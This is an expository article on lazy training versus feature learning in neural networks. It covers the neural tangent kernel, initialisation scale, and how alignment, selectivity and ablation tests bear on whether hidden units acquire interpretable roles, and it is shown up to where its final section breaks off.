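# Lazy training versus feature learning: how initialisation scale shapes what hidden units represent

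## What is a hidden unit before training, and what would count as giving it a role?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Between the input and the output are hidden units, each of which computes a single number. In the lazy regime, these units barely change from their random starting state, and the network fits the examples through many tiny weight adjustments. In the feature-learning regime, the units change substantially and come to depend on the data. The regime depends largely on the size of the starting weights and on how the network's output is scaled. The difference matters to anyone who wants to explain a trained network by explaining its parts, because a unit that barely changed during training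 may contain nothing learned to explain.

### The two-layer network

Much of the theory concerns a network with one hidden layer, which fits on a single line:

f(x) = α Σ a_i φ(w_i·x), with the sum running over units i = 1, …, n.

The input x is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Hidden unit i has its own list of d input weights, w_i. It multiplies each input number by the matching weight, adds up the results to get w_i·x, and applies an activation function φ. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With input weights (1, −1), for example, a ReLU unit returns 2 on the input (3, 1) and 0 on the input (1, 3). The direction of w_i determines which inputs the unit responds to, and its length scales the response. The network multiplies the activation of each of its n hidden units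 by an output weight a_i, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by the output multiplier α. The number of units, n, is called the width. Practical networks usually add a constant, the bias, inside φ and stack many such layers.

Training also needs data, a loss and a learning rule. The loss measures how wrong the outputs are. Here it is ½(f(x) − y)², averaged over the examples, where y is the correct answer for input x. The learning rule is gradient descent, which computes how the loss would change with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a researcher can record every weight, activation and gradient, so the difficulty lies in their complex interactions.

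For one example with error e = f(x) − y, the gradients for unit i are

∂L/∂a_i = α e φ(w_i·x) and ∂L/∂w_i = α e a_i φ′(w_i·x) x.

For a ReLU, φ′ is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is inactive. An example therefore doesn't change the unit's weights if the unit is inactive on it. If the unit is active, the example moves w_i along x, in proportion to the output weight a_i. All units share the same error, so their updates differ only because their weights differ.

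### Why the weights start out random

Suppose two units begin with the same input weights and the same output weight. They compute the same activation and receive the same gradients, so they stay identical throughout training. A layer of n such units can compute only what a single unit could. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, an early account of how to compute gradients for hidden units, called this the problem of symmetry breaking and solved it by starting from small random weights. The textbook chapter *Numerical Stability and Initialization* demonstrates the problem on a layer of 16 units. The largest difference between any two units' gradients is 0.00 with constant starting weights and between 0.09 and 0.21, over four runs, with random ones. The problem still arises when people enlarge a partly trained model by copying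 its units. *SPARKLING* (2026) shows that the copies receive identical gradients and stay identical until something breaks the symmetry.

In a deep network, the size of the random starting weights is tightly constrained. The same textbook chapter describes a classifier with ten hidden layers of 256 ReLU units each. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, the signal shrinks towards zero as it passes through the layers, and accuracy stays at 10%, the level of guessing among ten classes. At a standard deviation of 1, the numbers overflow. He initialisation, which sets the variance to 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit, keeps the signal at a steady size, and the network reaches about 86%. A network with one hidden layer is much less sensitive to the size of the starting weights. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it learns slowly during the first pass through the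 data but then reaches 87%. The initialisation scale of such a network can therefore be varied while still producing a network that works.

The random draw also makes each unit respond more to some features than to others before training. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any chosen direction is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.13 for d = 60 and 0.03 for d = 1,000. Most of these preferences are therefore weak, but in a large enough population a few units have fairly strong ones by chance. Such a preference can look like a role. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports that in networks with purely random weights, about 250 of the 43,264 units in one layer respond significantly more to faces than to other images. If no unit responded differently to faces, only about 20 would pass that significance threshold, so the preference is a real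 property of those random weights. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* requires a stronger response to faces than to every other category, at a far stricter threshold, and finds such units in trained networks but not in untrained ones. Whether an untrained unit "detects faces" thus depends on the criterion, and any claim that training gave a unit its role needs a comparison with the network at initialisation.

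### Random features and kernels

Suppose we draw the input weights at random, freeze them, and fit only the output weights a_i. The hidden units are then random features, which are n fixed functions of the input, and fitting the output weights is ordinary linear regression on those features. With enough width, this model can fit a lot of data even though training never changes the hidden units. It is the natural baseline for lazy training.

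What a random-features model can predict from its data depends on which inputs look alike to it. A kernel is a function that measures this, taking two inputs and returning their similarity. Kernel methods predict the answer for a new input by combining the training examples, each weighted according to its similarity to the new one. For a hidden layer the natural choice is the feature kernel, the average product of activations:

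K(x, x′) = (1/n) Σ φ(w_i·x) φ(w_i·x′).

In a wide layer the average barely depends on which weights came up in the draw. For ReLU units with standard Gaussian weights and inputs of length 1, K is close to 0.5 for two identical inputs, 0.16 for inputs at right angles and 0 for opposite ones. Only the angle between the inputs counts, and the task has had no influence at all. (The neural tangent kernel, central to the theory of lazy training, compares the network's gradients at two inputs where the feature kernel compares activations.)

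### Unit, direction, kernel

Researchers describe what a hidden layer represents at three levels, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

The finest level is the single unit. A monosemantic unit responds mainly to one kind of input, while a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated kinds.

The next possibility is a direction, which is a weighted combination of many units' activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains that a feature can lie along a direction that matches no individual unit. For example, two units might have activations of (3, 1) on pictures of cats and (1, 3) on pictures of cars. Both units respond to both subjects, so neither is monosemantic. But three times the first activation minus the second gives 8 for cats and 0 for cars, so the layer separates the two subjects along this direction.

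The feature kernel is coarser still, because it sums over units and so loses the information about which unit did what. *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* (van Meegen and Sompolinsky, 2024) illustrates this with two classes of input. In one network, each class activates a single unit, while in another, each class activates its own half of the units. With 100 units and activations of 1, the similarity of two inputs from the same class is 1/100 in the first network and 1/2 in the second, and the similarity of inputs from different classes is zero in both. The two kernels differ only by a factor of 50, yet the first network has one identifiable unit for each class and the second has fifty interchangeable ones. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) raises the same difficulty for the standard tools that compare representations, most of which ignore rotations of the activation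 space and so cannot detect how individual units respond. Many theorems about feature learning are about kernels, so they can establish that a layer has adapted to its task without establishing whether any unit in it has a describable role.

### Three tests of a role

"Role" is a loose word, but the literature measures three fairly definite things under that heading: alignment, selectivity and the effect of removal.

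Alignment compares a unit's input weights with a feature the researcher already knows. For a single feature direction v, the score is the cosine |w_i·v| / (‖w_i‖‖v‖). A unit is specialised if it scores high on one feature or one group of inputs. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this score for data that fall into 25 clusters. Each cluster c has a centre μ_c and its own direction v_c, and the correct answer for its members depends only on their position along v_c. A useful unit might combine μ_c and v_c, so the score S is the share of the weight vector's length that lies in the plane of the two, for whichever cluster fits best. The paper counts a unit as specialised when S is at least 0.9, a threshold that units with randomly reoriented weights essentially never reach.

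Selectivity is calculated from a unit's activations, not its weights. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, take the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, subtract its mean activation on all the other classes, and divide by the sum of the two. The index is 0 for a unit with the same mean activation on every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one class. For units already specialised to a cluster, Abedsoltan and colleagues instead use a score M, which is the mean squared activation on that cluster divided by the total over all clusters.

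A unit can get a perfect score on the alignment test without being selective for any cluster. In the 25-cluster data, cluster 7 has its centre along coordinate 7 and its predictive direction along coordinate 32. If a ReLU unit without bias has all its input weight on coordinate 32, its weight vector lies exactly in the plane for cluster 7, so S = 1. But coordinate 32 varies in the same way in every cluster, and the unit is active on half the inputs from each. Its selectivity score is M = 1/25, the same as for a unit with no preference among clusters. If all the weight is on coordinate 7 instead, S is still 1, but M rises to about 0.84 because only cluster 7 has large values there. Both units' weights match a direction that matters for cluster 7, but only the second unit's activation helps identify inputs from that cluster.

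Removal, which researchers usually call ablation, asks whether the unit matters to the output. The experimenter holds its activation at zero and measures the damage. In the two-layer network the output changes by exactly α a_i φ(w_i·x), so a beautifully selective unit whose output weight is zero has no effect at all. If training has run until the gradient for a_i is zero, removing the unit raises the average loss by

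½ α² a_i² × (mean of φ(w_i·x)²).

If we replace one unit with ten copies, each with a tenth of its output weight, the network computes the same function. But because the formula contains a square, removing one copy does only 1% of the damage that removing the original unit did, while removing all ten does the full damage. A small effect may therefore mean either that a unit is useless or that other units duplicate it.

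Experiments on real networks often find units that respond selectively to a feature but have little effect when removed. In a network that Morcos and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect. In image classifiers trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset, the correlation was −0.428. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) attributes the conflicting results in this literature to reliance on single-unit removal. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model with a readable unit that tracks the difference between function words and content words. Removing the unit barely changed the model's predictions, but removing the corresponding direction, which removes every unit's share of the feature, did 148 times as much damage as removing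 a random direction of equal size.

Single-unit effects can also be too small to measure reliably. When *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) scored units on two halves of the same data, the two rankings of individual neurons had a correlation of 0.059, close to chance; for groups of 100 neurons it was 0.781. The result can also depend on how a unit is removed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that setting neurons to zero and giving them activations resampled from other inputs led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons. A large effect on removal is therefore decent evidence that a unit matters, but a small effect is hard to interpret until someone has also removed the unit's likely duplicates.

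### Where the right answer is known

The alignment test needs a known feature, and photographs and text do not come with a list of the right ones. Theorists therefore use the teacher–student setting, which *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traces to work by Gardner and Derrida in 1989. A small network with fixed weights, the teacher, labels random inputs. In the notation used here, it might be Σ b_k φ(v_k·x), with only a handful of units. A second network, the student, trains on those labels without access to the teacher's weights. The right features are then the teacher's weight vectors v_k, and the experimenter can compute the alignment of every student unit with every teacher unit at every step. At the start, these overlaps are all of order 1/√d. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) defines specialisation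 as beginning when one overlap separates from the rest and grows to a size that no longer shrinks as d increases. The alternative is a student whose units all share the teacher's features redundantly. The setting slightly biases the question, because the teacher is itself made of units and so a one-to-one match always exists, which is not guaranteed for a real task.

Simon and colleagues reproduce a simple experiment in which the teacher has three ReLU units, the inputs have two dimensions, and two students have 200 units each. One student has an output multiplier of 0.0005 and the other 0.15. With the small multiplier, the student's input weights grow and gather around the teacher's three directions. With the large one, they hardly move, though the loss still falls. The scale of the starting weights has a similar effect, because doubling every weight in a two-layer ReLU network multiplies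 its output by four. For wide networks, Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, argues that if training is stable and every layer takes part in it, the choice of starting weights and learning rates has only one remaining degree of freedom, which runs from lazy training to feature learning.

Weights that cluster around a teacher's directions pass the alignment test, but only in two dimensions and on a task that is itself built from units. This result doesn't cover the selectivity and removal tests, or tasks with no teacher. The question is how much the size of the starting weights determines whether individual hidden units pass any of the three tests.

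## How can a network fit its data while its hidden units barely change?

A wide network can change its output a lot while each hidden unit changes very little, because under gradient descent the small changes all push the output in the same direction. You can check this by hand for a two-layer network with a single training example.

### Ten thousand small moves

For example, a network might have n = 10,000 ReLU units and an output multiplier of α = 1/√n = 0.01. Each input weight is drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, each output weight a_i is +1 or −1 at random, and the input x has length 1. The pre-activation w_i·x, which is the number a unit computes before applying φ, is typically about 1 in size and is positive for roughly 5,000 of the units. The network's initial output is only about 0.7 in size, because the terms with positive and negative output weights mostly cancel.

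Now suppose the correct answer is 1 higher than the current output, so that e = −1, and take one gradient step with a learning rate of 1. The input weights of an active unit change by 0.01 a_i x. Its pre-activation therefore moves by 0.01, upwards if a_i is +1 and downwards if a_i is −1. To find the effect on the output, multiply that move by α a_i:

0.01 × a_i × 0.01 a_i = 0.0001 a_i² = 0.0001.

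The change in output from each active unit includes the unit's output weight twice, once from the gradient and once from the output itself, so the weight's sign cancels. The 5,000 active units therefore each raise the output by 0.0001, or 0.5 in total. If the signs of these changes were random, they would add up to only about 0.007.

The other half comes from the output weights. Each of them changes by 0.01 φ(w_i·x), which adds 0.0001 φ(w_i·x)² to the output. The average of φ(w_i·x)² over all 10,000 units is 0.5, so the total is again 0.5. Together, the two halves raise the output by 1, which eliminates the error.

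With a different width, the individual moves change but the total doesn't:

| Width n | Move in each active unit's pre-activation | Effect on the output, per unit | Active units | Total effect of the input weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5,000 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 500,000 | 0.5 |

All the weights can also be treated as a single vector. With d = 100 and n = 10,000, this vector has an initial norm of about 1,005, and the step moves it a distance of 1. In a wider network, the initial norm is larger but the distance is still 1.

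Deeper networks behave similarly if every layer carries a factor of 1/√n, which is called NTK scaling. Pre-activations then move by about 1/√n, and individual weights between hidden layers by about 1/n (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2024, *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*). Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps. They found that the relative change in the weights shrank as 1/√n in the first and last layers and as 1/n in the layers between them.

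### Linear in the weights, but not in the input

When the weights move so little, a first-order Taylor expansion describes the network well. Let θ stand for all the weights together and θ₀ for their starting values. The linearised network is

f_lin(x) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. For the two-layer network this becomes

f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + α Σ [Δa_i φ(w_i·x) + a_i φ′(w_i·x) Δw_i·x],

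where a_i and w_i keep their starting values, and Δa_i and Δw_i are the changes during training. If every change doubles, the change in the output doubles too, so the model is linear in the weights. It is not linear in x, because the ReLUs are still there. Simon and colleagues contrast this with the deep linear network, another favourite of theorists, which has no activation functions and is therefore linear in its input but not in its weights.

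Training the linearised network amounts to linear regression on n(d + 1) fixed features of the input, one for each weight. The random-features model uses only n of these features, the activations φ(w_i·x). Its linearisation is exact because only the output weights change.

For the full network, the expansion leaves out the product of the two changes, Δa_i Δw_i·x, which shifts the output by roughly 0.0001 in the example above. It also ignores the fact that some units switch off. About 20 of the 10,000 units started with a pre-activation between 0 and 0.01 and fell below zero, and ignoring this adds an error of about 0.001. The linear approximation is therefore wrong by around a thousandth of the change in output.

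Any smooth model is close to its linearisation for the first few steps. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls training lazy when the two stay close until training stops. Lee and colleagues proved that this happens in wide networks under the squared loss if the learning rate is below a threshold. The largest gap between the two models' outputs during training shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the network's width.

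### The neural tangent kernel

The linearised network leads directly to a kernel. Suppose there are N training examples x_j with errors e_j = f(x_j) − y_j, and let the gradient steps be so small that training is effectively continuous. The weights then move at the rate

dθ/dt = −(1/N) Σ_j e_j ∇f(x_j).

The output at any input x, whether or not x is in the training set, changes at the rate ∇f(x)·dθ/dt. Substituting the first equation gives

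df(x)/dt = −(1/N) Σ_j Θ(x, x_j) e_j, with Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

The function Θ is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. Each training example changes the output at x in proportion to its own error and to its similarity to x, as measured by the NTK. This is kernel gradient descent. The equation is exact for any network trained in this way, but Θ generally changes along with the weights. In the lazy regime the gradients keep their initial values, so Θ is constant and we can calculate how the outputs change without tracking the weights.

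For the two-layer network,

Θ(x, x′) = α² Σ [φ(w_i·x) φ(w_i·x′) + a_i² φ′(w_i·x) φ′(w_i·x′) (x·x′)].

The first part comes from training the output weights and, with α = 1/√n, is exactly the feature kernel. The second part comes from training the input weights. In the worked example, each part equals 0.5 when x′ = x, so Θ(x, x) = 1. This is why a learning rate of 1 removed the error in one step. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 60°, the formulas in Chizat and colleagues' appendix give Θ = 0.47. A step that raises the output by 1 at one input therefore raises it by 0.47 at any input 60° away, whether or not there is any reason in the task to treat the two alike.

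The second part of the kernel shows that the input weights of a lazy network also contribute to learning, and here they account for half of it. Jacot and colleagues make the same point about deep networks, where the change in any single activation vanishes as width grows but the collective change does not.

### Each part of the error decays at its own rate

With a constant kernel, the training errors obey a linear equation that has an exact solution. If e is the vector of the N errors and H is the matrix with entries Θ(x_i, x_j)/N, then de/dt = −He. An eigenvector of H is a pattern of errors across the training examples that H only rescales, by a factor λ called the eigenvalue. The part of the error along an eigenvector shrinks as exp(−λt), independently of the rest.

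Two training inputs 60° apart give a minimal example. The diagonal entries of H are 0.5 and the off-diagonal entries are about 0.235. One eigenvector represents equal errors on the two inputs, with λ = 0.74, and the other represents equal and opposite errors, with λ = 0.26. At time 5, about 2.5% of the shared error remains, compared with 27% of the difference, so the network learns what the two examples have in common faster than it learns to tell them apart.

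A lazy network fits its data if every eigenvalue is positive, because every part of the error then eventually decays to zero. Jacot and colleagues prove that the eigenvalues are positive for infinitely wide networks with biases, when the inputs have length 1 and the activation function isn't a polynomial. Apart from a term due to the random initial output, the resulting predictions are those of kernel regression with the NTK. For squared loss, Lee and colleagues give formulas for the linearised network's weights and outputs at any time t, so these can be computed without running gradient descent.

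Fitting the data can take a long time, though. For 512 images of handwritten digits and a network of width 10,000, Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest eigenvalues as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first corresponds to an almost constant pattern, so it determines how fast the network corrects its average output. That part of the error halves in about 15 units of time, the second part in about 640 and the third in about 890. They then trained networks of widths 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on a target that differed from the initial output only along the second eigenvector. In theory, the output of an infinitely wide network moves towards such a target in a straight line. The wider the network they trained, the less its output strayed from that line.

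This ordering is also a reason to stop training early. Patterns with small eigenvalues are often noisier, and training can be stopped after the network has fitted the other patterns but before it fits these.

### Why the kernel stays fixed

The output and the kernel are sums over the same units, but the output changes by 1 while the kernel stays almost constant. When a unit's pre-activation moves by 0.01 a_i, the output changes in proportion to a_i², which is always positive, so the units' effects add up. The feature kernel changes in proportion to a_i, which is positive for half the units and negative for the other half, so the effects mostly cancel. In the worked example, the feature kernel at x′ = x starts at 0.5 and changes by only about 0.0001.

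Jacot and colleagues proved that in networks of any depth with smooth activation functions, the kernel at initialisation approaches a fixed function as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, regardless of the random draw of the weights. In this limit, the kernel stays the same throughout training. The depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights completely determine the function, so the labels do not affect it. In simulations with ReLU networks, 200 training steps visibly enlarged the kernel at width 500 but left it almost unchanged at width 10,000.

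The theorem holds the dataset fixed while the width grows. Lee and colleagues found that the gap between a network and its linearisation grows with the size of the dataset, although extra width can compensate. The gap also depends on the loss. Squared loss gives each output a finite target, but cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, keeps falling as the output for the correct class rises, so training keeps pushing the weights further. Lee and colleagues saw some outputs grow indefinitely under this loss, and the linear approximation could become much worse late in training. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) shows that with regularisation, an added penalty that keeps the solution finite, the approximation error still shrinks as 1/√n up to logarithmic factors. Without regularisation, the outputs diverge and the network leaves the lazy regime.

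### Making an image classifier lazy

Chizat and colleagues tested whether lazy training could explain the success of practical networks. In the expanded 2019 version of their paper, they trained VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They subtracted the network's initial output, so that its output started at zero, and multiplied the result by a factor α, which they raised in tenfold steps from 1, the standard setting, to 10^7. At α = 10^7, the network's output before multiplication needs to change by only one ten-millionth to change the final output by 1, so tiny changes in the weights are enough. They divided the squared loss by α², which kept the speed of training comparable, and trained each network for 70 passes through the data.

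To check that the networks had really become lazy, they measured the stability of activations. This is the share of all pairs of a ReLU unit and a test image for which the pre-activation has the same sign before and after training. If the final signs had nothing to do with the initial ones, the score would be around 50%. At 100%, every unit is active on exactly the same images as before training. (The single step in the worked example would score 99.8% on its one input.)

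As α rose, test accuracy fell substantially and then levelled off. Extra width often helps, so Chizat and colleagues also trained networks with seven or eight times the usual number of channels, which are the convolutional counterpart of hidden units. In the versions with α = 10^7 the average stability was 100%. They compared the results with published figures for linear classifiers on fixed features:

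| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Random features | – | 84.2% |
| Hand-designed features | – | 82.3% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The training accuracies show that the linearised networks failed to fit the training data, even though they had far more weights than they needed. The gaps of 28 points for VGG-11 and 34 for ResNet therefore reflect underfitting rather than overfitting or poor generalisation, which makes them harder to interpret as evidence against lazy training.

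Chizat and colleagues trace this failure to poor conditioning, meaning a very wide spread of eigenvalues. They computed the kernel of the VGG-11 network on 500 images, which gives 5,000 eigenvalues because the network has ten outputs. The top ten were about ten times larger than the rest, which then fell roughly in inverse proportion to their rank. At that rate, the part of the error tied to the 2,000th eigenvalue takes 100 times as long to decay as the part tied to the 20th, and 70 passes through the data are far too few. Images made of random pixels produced a similar spread, so the problem appears to lie in the architecture. The 61.7% figure therefore reflects one badly conditioned kernel after limited training, and it isn't a ceiling for models with fixed features, since random features reach 84.2%.

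Chizat and colleagues cite a better linearised result of 77.4%, from *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019). Arora, Du and colleagues computed the NTK of an infinitely wide convolutional network and solved the regression exactly, so slow decay couldn't limit its accuracy. The matching finite network, with 11 layers and no data augmentation, reached 82.9%. By this comparison, laziness lowers accuracy by between 5 and 6 points. In the shallowest networks, which had three layers, the kernel did better than the trained network, reaching 70.5% compared with 63.8%.

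### How much of the gap remains

Later work improved the kernels a great deal, but they still fall slightly short of trained networks. In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set 20-fold with altered copies of its images and reached 91.2% accuracy, the best result for a pure kernel method at the time. This is about as accurate as the standard networks in Chizat and colleagues' table, but a finite network of the same type as the kernel reaches 96.0%. The gap is still about 5 points, as it was in 2019, but at this level of accuracy the kernel makes more than twice as many mistakes as the network.

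The size of the gap between networks and kernels, and sometimes its direction, depends on the architecture. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020), a large comparison, found that kernels outperform fully connected networks but underperform convolutional ones. It also found that two ordinary training practices, large learning rates and weight decay (which shrinks the weights), break the correspondence between wide networks and their kernels. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs in 200 classes, Adlam and colleagues obtained 44.7% accuracy with a kernel, compared with published figures of 43.1% and 45.4% for two finite networks trained without augmentation.

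Fixed kernels do much worse when the answer depends on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input. Chizat and colleagues trained networks of 50 units on 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, labelled by a teacher network with three units. The error on new inputs rose with the initialisation scale until it levelled off at the error of the linearised model. The lazy networks still did worse when training was stopped at the best moment. In a 2026 review, Simon and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of linearised models, which often overestimate how much data a real network needs because they leave out feature learning.

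Atanasov and colleagues found that convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 under NTK scaling had worse test loss as their width increased from 64 channels. Test loss improved with width when they used a different scaling that preserves feature learning at any width. The first result suggests that practical networks are not simply narrow versions of their kernels, because widening them would then improve them by bringing them closer to the kernel limit.

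Recent experiments also cast doubt on how well the kernel describes networks of realistic size. In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) added a layer to a network and made the corresponding change to its NTK, but the prediction errors of the network and the kernel didn't change in matching ways. They also found that the NTK predicted about as well as a kernel that takes no account of training. These results are consistent with the theorems, which apply to sufficiently wide networks, but they suggest that the required width can be impractical. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) makes this case for a two-layer network whose inputs first pass through a simplified form of attention, the operation language models use to combine information from different parts of a text. ("Linearized" here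 refers to the simplified attention, not to a Taylor expansion in the weights.) At widths up to 4,096 the network did not converge to its kernel predictor, and the paper argues from the conditioning of the data that widths up to about 100,000 wouldn't be enough either.

Yet some realistic networks can train lazily. Lee and colleagues showed that a residual network with 1,024 channels matched its linearisation when trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026), another residual network, trained on a small part of CIFAR-10, also had a loss curve close to that of its linearised version. Adding random noise to the labels during training made the network follow a clearly different path, and its first-layer weights shrank noticeably.

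## Can a hidden unit in a lazily trained network have an interpretable role?

A hidden unit in a lazily trained network can have an interpretable role only by luck. Training barely changes the unit's random input weights, so it can align with a meaningful feature only if it happened to point that way at initialisation. In the worked example with 10,000 units and 100 input dimensions, the step that removed the whole error turned each active unit's weight vector by less than a tenth of a degree. How often a unit aligns by chance depends almost entirely on the number of input dimensions.

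### How often chance aligns a unit

The alignment score S that Abedsoltan and colleagues use is the share of a weight vector's length that lies in a given plane, and a unit counts as specialised at 0.9. For Gaussian starting weights every direction is equally likely, and the chance of a score of at least s is exactly

P(S ≥ s) = (1 − s²)^((d−2)/2).

This follows from choosing coordinates so that the first two weights lie in the plane. Let A be the sum of the squares of those two weights and B the sum of the squares of the other d − 2. Then S² = A/(A + B), so S ≥ s whenever A ≥ B s²/(1 − s²). For two standard Gaussian weights, A exceeds a value t with probability exp(−t/2). Substituting B s²/(1 − s²) for t gives a product of d − 2 independent factors, one for each weight outside the plane, and each factor averages √(1 − s²).

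Each extra dimension therefore multiplies the probability by the same factor, 0.44 for s = 0.9. The last column of the table gives the score that about one unit in 4,096 reaches by chance.

| Input dimension d | Chance that S ≥ 0.9 | Expected number among 4,096 units | Score reached by one unit in 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.44 | 1,785 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.0013 | 5 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 3 × 10^-7 | 0.001 | 0.78 |
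| 60 | 10^-21 | 5 × 10^-18 | 0.50 |
| 784 | 10^-282 | effectively 0 | 0.15 |

These figures are for one plane. The clustered data of Abedsoltan and colleagues have 60 dimensions and 25 planes, one for each cluster, so the chance is 25 times higher but still negligible. The randomly reoriented units in their baseline had slightly better odds than a uniform draw, because each unit kept the share of its weight that training had placed on the 25 coordinates that identify the cluster and the 25 that predict the answer.

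Lucky units therefore occur mainly with low-dimensional inputs, which are also the easiest to visualise. In the two-dimensional experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, about 29 of the 200 student units should start with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to any given teacher direction, so a single aligned unit is weak evidence of learning there. The last row of the table, for a 28 × 28 image, probably understates how often lucky units occur. Real images vary mostly along a few directions, and only the part of the weight vector along those directions has much effect on the unit's responses.

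Selectivity does not give a random unit an interpretable role either. In the 25-cluster data, the cluster that most strongly activates a ReLU unit with Gaussian weights and no bias accounts for about 6% of the unit's total squared activation, compared with 4% if the unit responded equally to all clusters. This preference is real, as are the face preferences in untrained networks, but it is too weak to justify naming the unit after that cluster.

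### Influence without a meaning

A random unit can still matter to the output, because training can choose its output weight. Suppose that the correct answer is v·x for some direction v of length 1. When the input weights are standard Gaussian, the average of w φ(w·x) over the draw is x/2. Setting α = 1 and

a_i = (2/n)(w_i·v)

therefore gives f(x) ≈ v·x. With 4,096 units and inputs of length 1, the error is typically around 0.03.

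Each unit's output weight here is proportional to its chance overlap with v. If the task changes so that the correct answer is u·x for some other direction u, the output weights become (2/n)(w_i·u), and a unit that used to raise the output may now lower it. Its activation on every input stays the same. An accurate description of what the unit responds to would therefore be identical for both tasks, so it can't explain why the unit helps with either.

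Removing a unit is even less informative when the input weights also train lazily. In the worked example, an active unit with a pre-activation of 1 and an output weight of 1 contributed 0.0100 to the output before training and 0.0102 afterwards. Setting its activation to zero removes all 0.0102, so the experimenter would mostly be measuring the random initialisation, which accounts for 98% of that contribution.

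### What random units cannot build cheaply

A random layer with enough units can support almost any function. Sun and Gilbert (2018), in *On the Approximation Capabilities of ReLU Neural Networks and Random ReLU Features*, proved that learning with random ReLU features is universally consistent, meaning that it approaches the best possible predictor given enough data and units. However, this can require a large number of units.

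Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, start with the easiest case, in which the target is v·x with v of length 1 and the features are random linear functions w_i·x. With n ≤ d/2 features, every readout lies in a random subspace that almost certainly leaves out much of v, so the mean squared error is at least a quarter of that of a network that always outputs zero. One linear unit with trained input weights would solve the task perfectly.

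Their main theorem concerns a target that is itself one ReLU unit with a bias, φ(v·x + b), on Gaussian inputs. If a readout from random features brings the mean squared error down to 1/50, then

n × max|a_i| ≥ exp(c d) / (200 d⁴),

where c is a positive constant. Either the number of units or the largest output weight must grow exponentially with the input dimension. The proof adds up about 6d² ReLU units to make a wave along one direction of the input. A wave along a random direction has almost no correlation with any function fixed in advance, so random features with moderate output weights cannot reproduce it. But if they could reproduce every ReLU unit in the sum, they could reproduce the wave as well. At least one of those units must therefore be out of reach, and because the random weights have no preferred direction, the result extends to every direction v.

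A second version of the theorem covers almost any features chosen without knowledge of the target, including those of a network whose input weights train lazily, but it guarantees only that some hard v exists. In contrast, gradient-based methods that train the input weights can learn a single ReLU unit on Gaussian inputs, although the proofs usually omit the bias. So one trained unit can represent a function that a lazy network would need an enormous number of units to represent, none of which resembles that function.

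However, the theorem is about very precise fits. The target's weight vector has norm d³, which is 216,000 for d = 60, while the permitted root-mean-square error is only 0.14. Yehudai and Shamir also prove that wide networks trained in this way can learn polynomials of bounded degree, though the required width grows exponentially with the degree. A lazy network can therefore do well on smooth, simple targets, but this doesn't make its units easier to interpret.

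### The same task, solved both ways

Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, trained lazy and feature-learning networks on a task where it is easy to say what a useful unit would do. Each input was a 5 × 5 image of a blurred blob, plus two extra inputs that signalled the context. The network had to output the blob's horizontal position in context A and its vertical position in context B. It had 100 ReLU hidden units and one output. The paper describes the size of the starting weights by an "initial weight scale" rather than a standard deviation or variance. This scale ranged from 0.01 for feature learning to 3 for lazy training, with 30 networks at each setting.

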